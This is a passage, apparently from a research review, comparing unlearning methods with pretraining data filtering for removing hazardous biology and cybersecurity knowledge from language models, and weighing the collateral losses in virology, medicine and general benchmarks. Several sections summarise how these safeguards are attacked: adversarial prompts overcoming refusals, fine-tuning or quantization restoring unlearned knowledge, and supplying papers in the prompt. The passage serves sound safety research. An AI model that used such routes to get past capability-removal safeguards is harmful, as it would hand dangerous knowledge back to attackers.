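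| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 (50%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (36%) | 80.0 → 58.0 (60%) |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 (96%) | 63.0 → 57.0 (84%) | 64.0 → 67.0 (all) |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi scored at about chance on MMLU's introductory virology questions. Zephyr lost at least as large a share of its introductory virology knowledge as of the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU targeted. The MMLU average barely reflects this loss because virology and computer security together make up about 2% of the questions.

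Each of these subjects has only one or two hundred questions, so a change of a few points could be chance. Mixtral's apparent gain in college computer science is surely noise, and Yi's six-point loss may be too. The drops of 15 to 38 points in virology and computer security are too large to dismiss as chance.

The damage shrank quickly as subjects became less related to the target, and college biology lost at most five points. One likely reason is that RMU learned to disrupt anything resembling the papers it was given, and an elementary question about viruses resembles them much more than a question about cell division does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much" and blame the Wikipedia text, which did not show where hazardous virology ends. They released their unused biology and programming collections, hoping later methods could use them. The biology collection alone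 would not solve the problem, since they had used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the WMDP questions.

Every model kept more of its computer security knowledge than of its virology knowledge, after losing a similar share of its hazardous knowledge in the two fields. On these figures, cybersecurity was somewhat easier than virology to separate from related subjects, the opposite of what theory suggested. But the main worry about cybersecurity was that models would lose programming ability, and the college computer science test is a weak measure of that, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions about algorithms without being able to write or debug a program.

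The loss matters most to people who defend computer systems. For example, Li and colleagues write that a better understanding of how to detect unusual network activity could help an attacker blend in, or help the operator of a power grid notice the attack. In biology, they think a developer could remove some mainly offensive categories of knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, with little harm to work on vaccines or treatments. They conclude that WMDP-Bio may be the most useful part of the benchmark for unlearning.

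### Chemistry, law, physics and economics

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement. They judged in advance that unlearning chemistry might not be worthwhile, but reported no experiment showing that it would remove too much useful capability. The later WMDP comparisons discussed below cover only biology, cybersecurity or both, so they do not show how much capability a model would lose by unlearning hazardous chemistry.

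The chemistry scores are still useful as a check on selectivity. After RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, the model scored 45.8% on WMDP-Chem, the same as before. Yi fell from 58.6% to 55.4% and Mixtral from 55.2% to 54.7%. RMU therefore did little damage to knowledge of a hazardous subject it did not target, so developers who want protection in chemistry cannot expect to get it as a side effect. SSD lowered Zephyr's chemistry score to 33.8%, along with many of its other scores.

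A smaller experiment in the same paper removed knowledge of ordinary school and university subjects, using paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks as the text to forget. All three runs used Zephyr, which scored 58.6% on MMLU before unlearning.

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Neighbouring subject | Score on the neighbour | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 57.1 |
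| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 55.0 |

Part of each fall in MMLU is intended, because the test includes the removed subject. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects is a better guide to unintended losses. Jurisprudence, which is nearly the same subject as law, kept only 26% of its above-chance accuracy, while econometrics, which is largely statistics, kept 79%. Accuracy in mathematics started too close to chance to be very informative. The unintended loss measured for one method on one model can therefore be slight or severe, depending on which neighbouring subject the experimenters test.

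*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score on the economics task, 14.2%, with 57.2% on MMLU. The method looks for confident statements that the evidence does not support, then traces them to particular units in the network and weakens those. But 14.2% is not obviously a better result than the 25% expected by chance. To score much worse than chance, a model has to avoid the right answers systematically, which suggests that some of the knowledge is still there.

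### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have continued to use Zephyr-7B, which makes it possible to compare them with the original RMU results.

| Source of the figures | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | −1.0 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | RMU | 64 → 29 | 45 → 27 | 58 → 55 | −3 |
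| | NPO | 64 → 27 | 45 → 30 | 58 → 44 | −14 |
| | BS-S | 64 → 26 | 45 → 27 | 58 → 54 | −4 |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | RMU | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 | −18.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 64.5 → 24.7 | 44.5 → 24.3 | 60.8 → 24.3 | −36.5 |
| | UUE-L | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 | −11.5 |

The measured capability loss from RMU on this one model ranges from 1 point to more than 18. This range is wider than the gap between RMU and any newer method in the same paper, so a claim to have beaten RMU depends heavily on how well the experimenters ran RMU.

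The results may differ partly because the teams tested different MMLU subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes its MMLU measure as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. In Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr, the average score on the four neighbouring subjects fell from 58.9% before RMU to 45.8% after it, not far from the later paper's drop from 60.8% to 42.4%. If this explains the difference, the 18-point loss reported as general is largely a loss in subjects close to the hazardous ones.

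#### Restricting the edit to unused directions

UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, is designed to keep unlearning from affecting retained knowledge. It inserts small modules (adapters) into the model's middle layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The researchers first record the model's activity on retained text and find the directions with almost no activity. The adapters can then change the model's activity only in those directions.

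In symbols, let the columns of H_R be the activity vectors for retained text and let E be the edit. N is the projection onto the directions whose strength in the retained text, measured by an eigenvalue of H_R·H_Rᵀ, is below a threshold γ. Requiring that E = E·N limits the disturbance to retained text:

‖E·H_R‖ ≤ √γ × ‖E‖

The same restriction limits what the method can remove. If H_F holds the activity for the target text, the edit changes that activity by E·N·H_F. When the target uses only directions that retained text also uses, N·H_F is zero and the edit does nothing. This makes the argument about entanglement exact, because a method that leaves retained knowledge undisturbed can remove only the part of the target that is separate from it.

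The results are consistent with this limit. UUE-L, a compact version of the method, lost less on MMLU than RMU did in the same tests, but it left Zephyr at 35.8% on WMDP-Bio, well above chance. In a trial that removed knowledge of invented authors from Phi-1.5B, a smaller model, raising γ tenfold from its usual setting lowered general utility from 0.520 to 0.504 with essentially no extra forgetting, while reducing it tenfold weakened the forgetting. Moving the edit from the middle layers to the first six had a larger effect, lowering utility to 0.458, perhaps because the disturbance carries through every later layer.

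The researchers also tested the main version, UUE, on other models:

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio afterwards | WMDP-Cyber afterwards | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | RMU | 45.7 | 31.7 | 43.9 → 41.0 |
| Phi-1.5B | UUE | 40.5 | 28.3 | 43.9 → 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 46.9 | 28.3 | 63.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | UUE | 31.6 | 22.9 | 63.1 → 59.0 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 51.2 | 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
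| Yi-34B | UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |

UUE scores higher on MMLU in each pair, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but there are reasons for caution. For RMU on Yi-34B, the paper's MMLU and cybersecurity scores match those of Li and colleagues to the decimal, but its biology score is 51.2% where they reported 30.7%. UUE's 45.2% would be clearly worse than 30.7%. The paper's starting scores for Llama-3-8B, 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity, also look swapped, since GPT-4 scored only 55.3% on the cybersecurity questions.

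#### Steering the model while it runs

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, an unlearning system that requires no training. GUARD-IT sorts the texts to be forgotten into topics and stores the model's average activity on each. A small separate program compares every incoming query with these topics. If the query is similar enough to one, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activity away from that topic. Otherwise, the model runs as normal.

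On Zephyr, GUARD-IT reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47% and MMLU accuracy from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues compare this with RMU, which scored 28.20% and 57.50%. However, their Zephyr started with a higher MMLU score than the one Li and colleagues used in 2024, and the loss of 0.85 points is only slightly smaller than the 1.0 that Li and colleagues measured for removing two subjects.

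A small average loss is also to be expected from this design, because most MMLU questions have nothing to do with hacking and never trigger the steering. Any damage should fall on questions that resemble the targeted material, many of which will be legitimate questions about computer security, and a single MMLU average cannot measure that damage.

#### Whether the trade-off has improved

The newer methods are clearly better than gradient ascent, and better than NPO on Zephyr. Progress beyond RMU is harder to see. BS-S removed slightly more biology knowledge than RMU in the same tests but lost one more point on MMLU. GUARD-IT's advantage is a fraction of a point, and UUE's depends on an RMU baseline much weaker than the original. RMU had already reduced the loss in general capability to one or two points in 2024, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

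There was much more room for improvement in the adjacent domain, but the later papers report less about it. The main WMDP comparisons from Turani and colleagues and from Li, Wang and colleagues summarise all retained knowledge in one MMLU score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* puts more emphasis on neighbouring subjects but combines their results, so a reader cannot tell whether the models retained their knowledge of virology. The 2024 breakdown is still the more useful guide to who is affected by the losses.

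Coding and long answers get even less attention in these comparisons. MT-Bench includes some programming questions, but Li and colleagues give only the overall score. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model can still write a page of coherent explanation. Turani and colleagues measured a related problem on TOFU by using a classifier to rate how intelligible a model's answers about removed authors were. After GradDiff had removed 5% of the authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's utility was 0.62, almost unchanged from 0.63, but its intelligibility rating had fallen from 0.86 to 0.05.

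Nonsense may be an acceptable reply to a request for help with a weapon, but it would not help a student asking an elementary question about viruses. RMU's results on virology suggest that such questions can trigger the same disruption.

Damage can also build up when a developer has to unlearn more than once. Turani and colleagues removed knowledge of invented authors in ten successive rounds, testing eight methods based on further training on models of two sizes. In eight of the 16 combinations of method and model size, the combined score for forgetting and utility had fallen to zero by the last round. A developer who plans to remove newly discovered hazards from a model every few months should probably expect more damage than a single round suggests.

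### Durability

Li and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether RMU removes knowledge or only makes it inaccessible. Simple classifiers (linear probes) that they trained to pick out the right WMDP answers from the unlearned models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts soon overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals but got only gibberish from the unlearned version.

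However, when Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, and then trained it on cybersecurity text, its performance on WMDP-Cyber recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from models whose weights anyone can download. Because RMU alters only three layers, they wrote, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers.

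The experiment does not establish how much of the knowledge had survived, because the text used for the extra training contained relevant material and the model may have learned some of it afresh. Separating the two would require giving the same training to a model that had never seen the subject and comparing how quickly each reached the same score. Still, other work also finds that unlearned knowledge often comes back after modest further training. Turani and colleagues note that even rounding a model's parameters to lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, can partly undo unlearning.

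This could explain the small losses in the tables. If most of a model's knowledge of biology is still in the layers that RMU never changed, it is not surprising that college biology scores hold up. The one-point loss on MMLU may come from hiding hazardous knowledge, and removing it could lower the score more. It would therefore be misleading to compare that one point with the loss from filtering and conclude that unlearning gives the same protection with less damage to capabilities.

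The newer methods that reduce capabilities the least are not designed to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights. GUARD-IT leaves every parameter unchanged, and Turani and colleagues say that anyone with access to the weights can recover the original model. UUE's adapters are detachable by design, and removing them restores the original computation. Both methods could be useful to a company that controls access to its model, but neither offers protection once the weights are public.

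Methods built to withstand further training tend to reduce general capability more. The best known is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which simulates attempts to retrain the model and penalises it for recovering the hazardous knowledge. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by more than ten points, several times the drop RMU caused in the original WMDP experiments. The loss may be smaller in larger models, as Glarou and Jaggi found when they combined filtering with training that made medicine harder to relearn.

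## Language models trained from scratch on filtered web text

Filtering leaves less doubt than unlearning about whether a model lacks the hazardous knowledge. But measuring which capabilities are lost to filtering takes at least two full training runs, which few groups outside the large AI companies can afford. EleutherAI trained its fairly small models under a computing contract worth $476,000.

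Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and a team at EleutherAI each published such a comparison for weapons-related knowledge in August 2025, and EleutherAI revised its paper in February 2026. Both teams concluded that filtering did little or no harm to unrelated abilities. Their evidence is fairly good for general ability but much more limited for biology, chemistry and medicine.

### How Anthropic chose its filter

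Chen and colleagues scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They tried six scoring methods, which needed very different amounts of compute. The method that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, to judge each document against a written description of prohibited content. Another needed less because its classifier was a much smaller model, which they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. A third method compared the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a "canary" model specialised in harmful text. If the canary predicted a document much better, the document probably resembled the harmful text. The methods that needed the least compute relied on pairs of adjacent words or on a list of hazardous names.

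The team compared most of these methods by their F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, with recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model and tested two additions to it. One also flagged documents that often used the hazardous names, and the other had Sonnet judge documents in a second step.

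Adding the list of names did not consistently improve filtering. The two-step filter with Sonnet failed, since models trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents used to calculate the F1 scores differed too much from real pretraining text. A high classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and developers may have to train models to find out.

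### Results of the Anthropic experiment

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, with and without filtering, and compared them on WMDP, on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, and on broader tests of general ability. For prose and code they used perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and converted it into a score:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

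A score of 1 means no change, and 0.99 means that perplexity rose by 1%.

The team varied the threshold to see how each ability changed as the filter removed more text. Aggressive filtering mainly reduced ability in chemistry and biology, as expected if a classifier's mistakes fall mostly on neighbouring subjects. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and no other test showed a significant drop. Results in mathematics were noisy, and filtering appeared to hurt at some thresholds and help at others.

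These results are limited evidence of how filtering affects knowledge in adjacent fields, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing on WMDP. A model that knows so little about hazardous science probably also knows little advanced chemistry or biology that filtering could remove. The 33% fall in above-chance accuracy is also imprecise. If the margins of error on the two scores are independent, the true figure could be between about 28% and 39%.

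Even a score of 0.99 on prose or code might represent a noticeable waste of training compute. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats and falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier examples. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% rise in perplexity, which adds 0.01 nats, or 0.5%, to the loss. An unfiltered model could reach that loss with about 10% less compute.

Chen and colleagues also chose their threshold after seeing results at several settings, which tends to make the chosen one look slightly better than it is. They describe the model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of the corpus that the filter removed, so their result is hard to extrapolate to a larger model. About two-thirds of the measurable hazardous knowledge remained after filtering. A developer who wanted to remove more would have to lower the threshold, which would probably hurt performance in chemistry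 and biology first.

### EleutherAI's filtered models

EleutherAI's unfiltered model had more hazardous knowledge, and filtering removed a larger share of it. EleutherAI trained each model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of more selective text, about 30% of it academic, in a phase it calls annealing. That is more science than developers usually include, and EleutherAI chose the mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on hazardous biology and so make the test of the filter harder.

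Both filters used only the list of terms in the first phase, so they treated 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens identically. In the second phase, the strong filter still used only the list, while the weak filter removed a document flagged by the list only if the classifier also flagged it.

EleutherAI measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio designed to limit test-taking shortcuts. The robust version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the researchers don't show the model the options together, and they compare the probabilities it gives to each answer. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. All figures are percentages.

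| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |

After correction for guessing, the strongly filtered model kept 58% of its hazardous knowledge on the robust questions and none on the cloze questions. The weakly filtered model kept 50% on the robust questions and 16% on the cloze questions. On MMLU, the strongly filtered model kept 91% of its above-chance accuracy, and the weakly filtered model kept more than 99%.

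Filtering probably did not cause the weakly filtered model's seven-point gain on LAMBADA. The unfiltered model scored 63% on LAMBADA before the annealing phase and 47% after it, so something in that phase made the score unstable. LAMBADA accounts for nearly all of the 1.8-point rise in the weakly filtered model's average over the four general tests, so the average is a poor summary.

These models were also weak for their size. On the robust questions, EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model of similar size, scored 65%. A more capable model would have more ability to lose, both in general and in subjects close to the filtered material.

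### Whether general ability fell

The paper's abstract reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7-point drop on MMLU under the strong filter. In a blog post about the work, EleutherAI acknowledges "slight regressions in MMLU" for this filter but considers them minor, stressing that the list removed about a tenth of the training data with little effect on most tests.

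EleutherAI trained two further models that used the classifier throughout the first phase, and their scores suggest that the fall was real. The two models that used only the list of terms in the annealing phase both scored 43.2% on MMLU, whichever filter they had in the first phase. The two that also used the classifier during annealing scored 44.8% and 43.9%. So the loss seems to come from the annealing phase, where scientific text was most concentrated and the list alone removed almost twice as many documents as the list and classifier together.

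But chance differences between training runs could be just as large. Before annealing, the unfiltered model scored 42.8% on MMLU, the model filtered with the list alone scored 43.5%, and the model with the milder two-stage filter scored only 41.0%. A milder filter should not do more damage than a harsher one, so a gap of two points can apparently arise without filtering causing it. With only one model per setting, there is no way to tell how much of the 1.7 points is due to the filter.

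The weak filter's loss of only 0.1 points in the main results is uncertain too. In a separate check, EleutherAI trained two models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, in case the filtered model was less familiar with the format. Before this training, the unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and the weakly filtered one 44.7%, a gap of 1 point. Afterwards they scored 43.6% and 41.6%, a gap of 2 points.

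A loss of zero to two points on MMLU seems the most reasonable estimate for either filter. That is close to the drop of one or two points from RMU in the original WMDP experiments. PIQA and HellaSwag scores changed by less than a point, so any general loss of capability at this scale was small.

### Biology and medicine

EleutherAI split MMLU subjects into two groups to check whether filtering also harmed knowledge close to what was removed. One group was school and college biology, chosen as harmless biology that a model should keep, and the other was the 53 subjects EleutherAI considered unrelated to the filter. The paper plots the scores for both groups but does not give the numbers. Its conclusion that there was no apparent net degradation covers only abilities outside biology.

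EleutherAI put virology and medical genetics in neither group because it thought they overlapped too much with WMDP. That is a good reason not to require a filtered model to keep them, but it means the split can't be used to tell whether filtering damaged introductory virology, where RMU did the most damage to legitimate knowledge. School and college biology together have only about 450 questions, so a loss of a few points there would be hard to detect.

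The overall MMLU score is a poor measure of performance in these subjects, because school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics together make up about 5% of the questions. Under the weak filter, a half-point rise in the other subjects would have offset an 11-point fall in these four.

By the same arithmetic, the strong filter's loss, if it was real, probably extended beyond biology. If the four subjects had dropped from 50% to guessing, the overall score would have fallen by only 1.3 points, not the 1.7 it did. Some of the rest probably came from medicine. The 53 supposedly unrelated subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, and EleutherAI's filters removed a good deal of medical text. Biology and medicine together account for about 11% of MMLU, so an average loss of 15 points across them would explain the whole fall. In that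 case, the filter would have caused a large loss in subjects close to the removed material rather than a small loss across all subjects. This remains a guess, because EleutherAI does not report medicine separately.

### What the filters removed by mistake

EleutherAI built its list of terms from the hazardous biology papers that come with WMDP. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers and then check whether each one was relevant to biological risk. EleutherAI kept a term if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers were in hazardous ones. A random sample of 100 terms from the final list includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells", "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories use in routine genetic tests. A document needed only two listed terms to be flagged, so an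 ordinary article on how vaccines work could easily qualify.

The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in labelled tests. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were hazardous, was 58% on documents that came with WMDP and 44% after EleutherAI added web pages labelled by a language model. Precision was this low even though more than a third of the test documents were hazardous.

Precision on the web was probably much lower, because hazardous documents are much rarer there. The filter for one of EleutherAI's additional models allows a rough estimate. It used the same list, but removed a flagged document only if the classifier put the probability of hazardous content above 50%. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the list alone. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the 35 million documents removed by the list as hazardous.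 The true proportion could be higher, because the classifier learned mostly from scientific papers and may have missed hazardous text in other forms.

The classifier made many mistakes of its own at the setting EleutherAI used for the weak filter, which removed a document if any passage had more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. EleutherAI printed a few randomly chosen documents that this filter had taken out of the annealing data:

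- A Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of COVID-19.
- A news report on oil prices during the pandemic.
- A programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering.
- Papers on Crohn's disease and on hepatitis B.
- An article on the rejection of lung transplants.
- An answer about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria.

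Losing the basketball article hardly matters, since the web has plenty of other text about sport. Losing the medical documents matters more, because scientific papers made up most of what the filters removed from the annealing data. A model that has read less about hepatitis and transplants should be less useful to a doctor, but this loss would not show up in any of EleutherAI's published scores. Removing single tokens instead of whole documents would keep most of the medical text, and Rathi and Radford found that it removes the targeted knowledge just as well with less damage to harmless abilities.

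The theoretical arguments predicted that a more precise filter would reduce the cost without letting more hazardous knowledge through. The model with the 50% threshold is a partial test of this prediction. EleutherAI found that it learned more hazardous knowledge than the models trained with the strong or weak filter, scoring higher than both on the robust questions (38.0%) and the cloze questions (29.4%). Its MMLU score of 44.1% was between theirs, so removing about a ninth as many documents in pretraining brought no clear gain in general ability. Some of the documents that looked like mistakes must have contained relevant knowledge, or the classifier was missing too much. EleutherAI came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is a reasonable conclusion from the general tests, but a test of medical knowledge might have led to the opposite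 one.

Both teams also developed their filters with material tied to the WMDP questions, which a developer facing an unfamiliar hazard would not have. EleutherAI's list came from a collection that includes the papers behind those questions. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic answers to WMDP questions and to harmless science questions from MMLU, then judged the trained models on questions from the same two tests. Filters selected this way will tend to look more accurate on WMDP and MMLU than on other material.

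### Replacing the removed text

Both teams compensated for the text they removed, so neither measured what a developer would lose by only deleting the flagged documents.

Chen and colleagues drew on the larger pool to replace each document they filtered out with a new one. This approach suits a developer with more text than it can train on, because filtering then only swaps one document for another.

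EleutherAI trained its filtered models on some documents twice to make up for the text it had removed. The filter removed 8.42% of documents. If these were of average length, about 458 billion of the original 500 billion tokens remained, and about 42 billion had to be repeated. The real amount was probably somewhat larger, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. Models should learn less from repeated text than from new text, so this design captures a little of the capability lost by training on a smaller corpus.

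Filtering should reduce a model's capabilities most when the developer has already used nearly all the good text available on a specialised subject and has nothing equivalent to replace what was removed.

Under the weak filter, EleutherAI also replaced the documents it removed from the annealing data with others that had passed the classifier. The weakly filtered model therefore lost fewer harmless papers than the strongly filtered one and received other scientific text in place of those it did lose. In theory, both differences should help, so this comparison cannot show which one explains its better MMLU score.

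Neither team trained a control model on a corpus with as many documents removed at random as the filter removed. Comparing that model with the filtered one would separate the effect of losing biology text from the effect of having less text overall.

### The cost of running the filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles. In EleutherAI's experiment, filtering errors were common, but the filtering used little compute.

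EleutherAI estimates that training one model took 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The filter that needed the most computation, which used the classifier in both phases, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many as training. About half of those 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations were used to generate synthetic examples with Llama for training the classifier, and less than a third to run the classifier over the corpus. The weak filter took 0.61% as many operations as training.

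Filtering should take a smaller percentage of training compute for larger models, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same corpus, the overhead would be about 0.08%.

Relative to training, the filter took more machine time than its operation count would suggest, presumably because the chips were idle or underused for much of the filtering run. The run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the about 15,600 needed to train one model. EleutherAI could spread those hours over several models, and better engineering would probably reduce them.

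### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

EleutherAI compared its filters with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, changes a model's internal activity. The method adds small trainable modules at six of the model's 32 layers. Training makes the model's activity on hazardous text orthogonal to what it was before, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's internal activity to bring the hazardous knowledge back out and the model learns to withstand this.

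The table gives EleutherAI's percentage scores for models with circuit breaking (CB), with and without latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no CB | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 55.75 |
| Unfiltered + CB | 29.49 | 29.09 | 43.61 | 50.50 |
| Unfiltered + CB + LAT | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 | 54.92 |
| Weak filter + CB | 25.46 | 26.77 | 41.45 | 54.40 |
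| Weak filter + CB + LAT | 29.95 | 23.88 | 43.52 | 55.84 |
| Strong filter + CB | 25.00 | 26.12 | 39.45 | 48.03 |
| Strong filter + CB + LAT | 27.76 | 23.98 | 42.08 | 56.18 |

Circuit breaking alone lowered scores by 1.3 points on MMLU and by more than five on HellaSwag, a test unrelated to biology. Combined with latent adversarial training, it lowered scores by 2.2 points on MMLU and by less than one on HellaSwag.

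Theory predicted that unlearning would reduce general capabilities more than filtering when both removed the same amount of knowledge. The model trained with the strong filter and the one unlearned through circuit breaking with latent adversarial training allow a fairly direct check, since both scored 24.44% on the cloze questions. The filtered model scored half a point higher on MMLU and one point higher on HellaSwag. These differences are in the predicted direction but too small to mean much. Circuit breaking also removed more knowledge as measured by the robust questions, so it arguably achieved more removal with a similar loss of capability. These results support the prediction less than the experiments with invented authors did.

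Filtering is more durable than methods applied after pretraining because undoing it takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute, according to the review of earlier work in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

A developer can also use both methods. EleutherAI found that the combination resisted a wider range of attacks, but the capability loss varied widely. Combining the strong filter with plain circuit breaking lowered scores by 5.5 points on MMLU and 7.7 on HellaSwag, more than the two methods did separately. Combining the weak filter with the adversarial version lowered the MMLU score by only 1.4 points and didn't lower the HellaSwag score. The loss seems to depend more on how carefully a developer applies the second safeguard than on whether they add one.

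### Supplying the missing knowledge

Supplying information in the prompt can restore some of what a filtered model loses. EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without help, or by anyone with the abstract. The models answered each question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

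The filtered models scored close to guessing when they answered from memory. EleutherAI reports that when given the abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, but not quite. The remaining gap may exist because a model answers best when it can combine a document with its own background knowledge. If so, filtering causes a small loss in related abilities that supplying documents cannot remove.

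This ability makes filtering less damaging for legitimate users. If a company gave only approved virologists access to sensitive papers, as EleutherAI suggests, it could serve them and the general public with the same filtered model instead of training a second one on the sensitive material.

The recovery is probably less complete in real work than in this test, where each abstract contained the answer and the models did not have to search for it or choose between conflicting papers. A researcher planning an experiment draws on dozens of papers and on practical knowledge that nobody has written down in one place. Someone who does not know which document to ask for would gain even less.

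An attacker who already has the right document benefits in the same way. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but once EleutherAI had fine-tuned them on hazardous papers, every model it tested could answer the questions when given the abstract. EleutherAI points out that a person who can search for such documents could also read them without a model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may need the model to explain the paper.

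## Scaling experiments with document and token filtering

Chen and colleagues and EleutherAI each reported results for one size of model, so their experiments cannot show whether filtering reduces other capabilities more or less as models grow. Both teams also filtered whole documents, which discarded much harmless text. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published experiments in which they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared removing documents with removing single tokens. Token filtering removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering did. It slightly reduced ability in biology and had no visible effect on exam scores in other subjects.

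### Medicine as the target and biology as its neighbour

Medicine suits experiments on small models because the web has plenty of medical text and researchers have published large sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford define medicine by the topics of those exams. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, medical genetics, virology and immunology. It excludes non-medical genetics and biochemistry, animal behaviour, psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

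The boundary between what is kept and what is removed therefore falls within the life sciences. How a cell copies its DNA counts as biology, which the model should keep, while a mutation that causes an inherited disease counts as medicine, which the filter should remove. A filter that confuses the two will remove biology text. Even a perfect filter could weaken the model's knowledge of biology, since people also learn biology from reading about disease, and a model may too. Rathi and Radford measured biology separately from the other retained subjects, so their results would show either kind of damage. Their design cannot measure the loss to virologists, because virology is part of what they set out to remove.

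### Labelling single tokens

Documents are fairly easy to label, since a language model can read each one and judge its subject, but labelling every token is harder. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They took an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had Claude models describe each feature and decide whether it was medical. About 600 medical features remained after they discarded those with unreliable descriptions.

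They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then labelled any token next to a medical one if it even weakly activated a single feature, and repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. They did this to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the word "catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It had to use context, because "virus" can refer to an infection or a malicious program. They trained two language models of 224 million parameters, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined internal activations. On web text, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-large,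 a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

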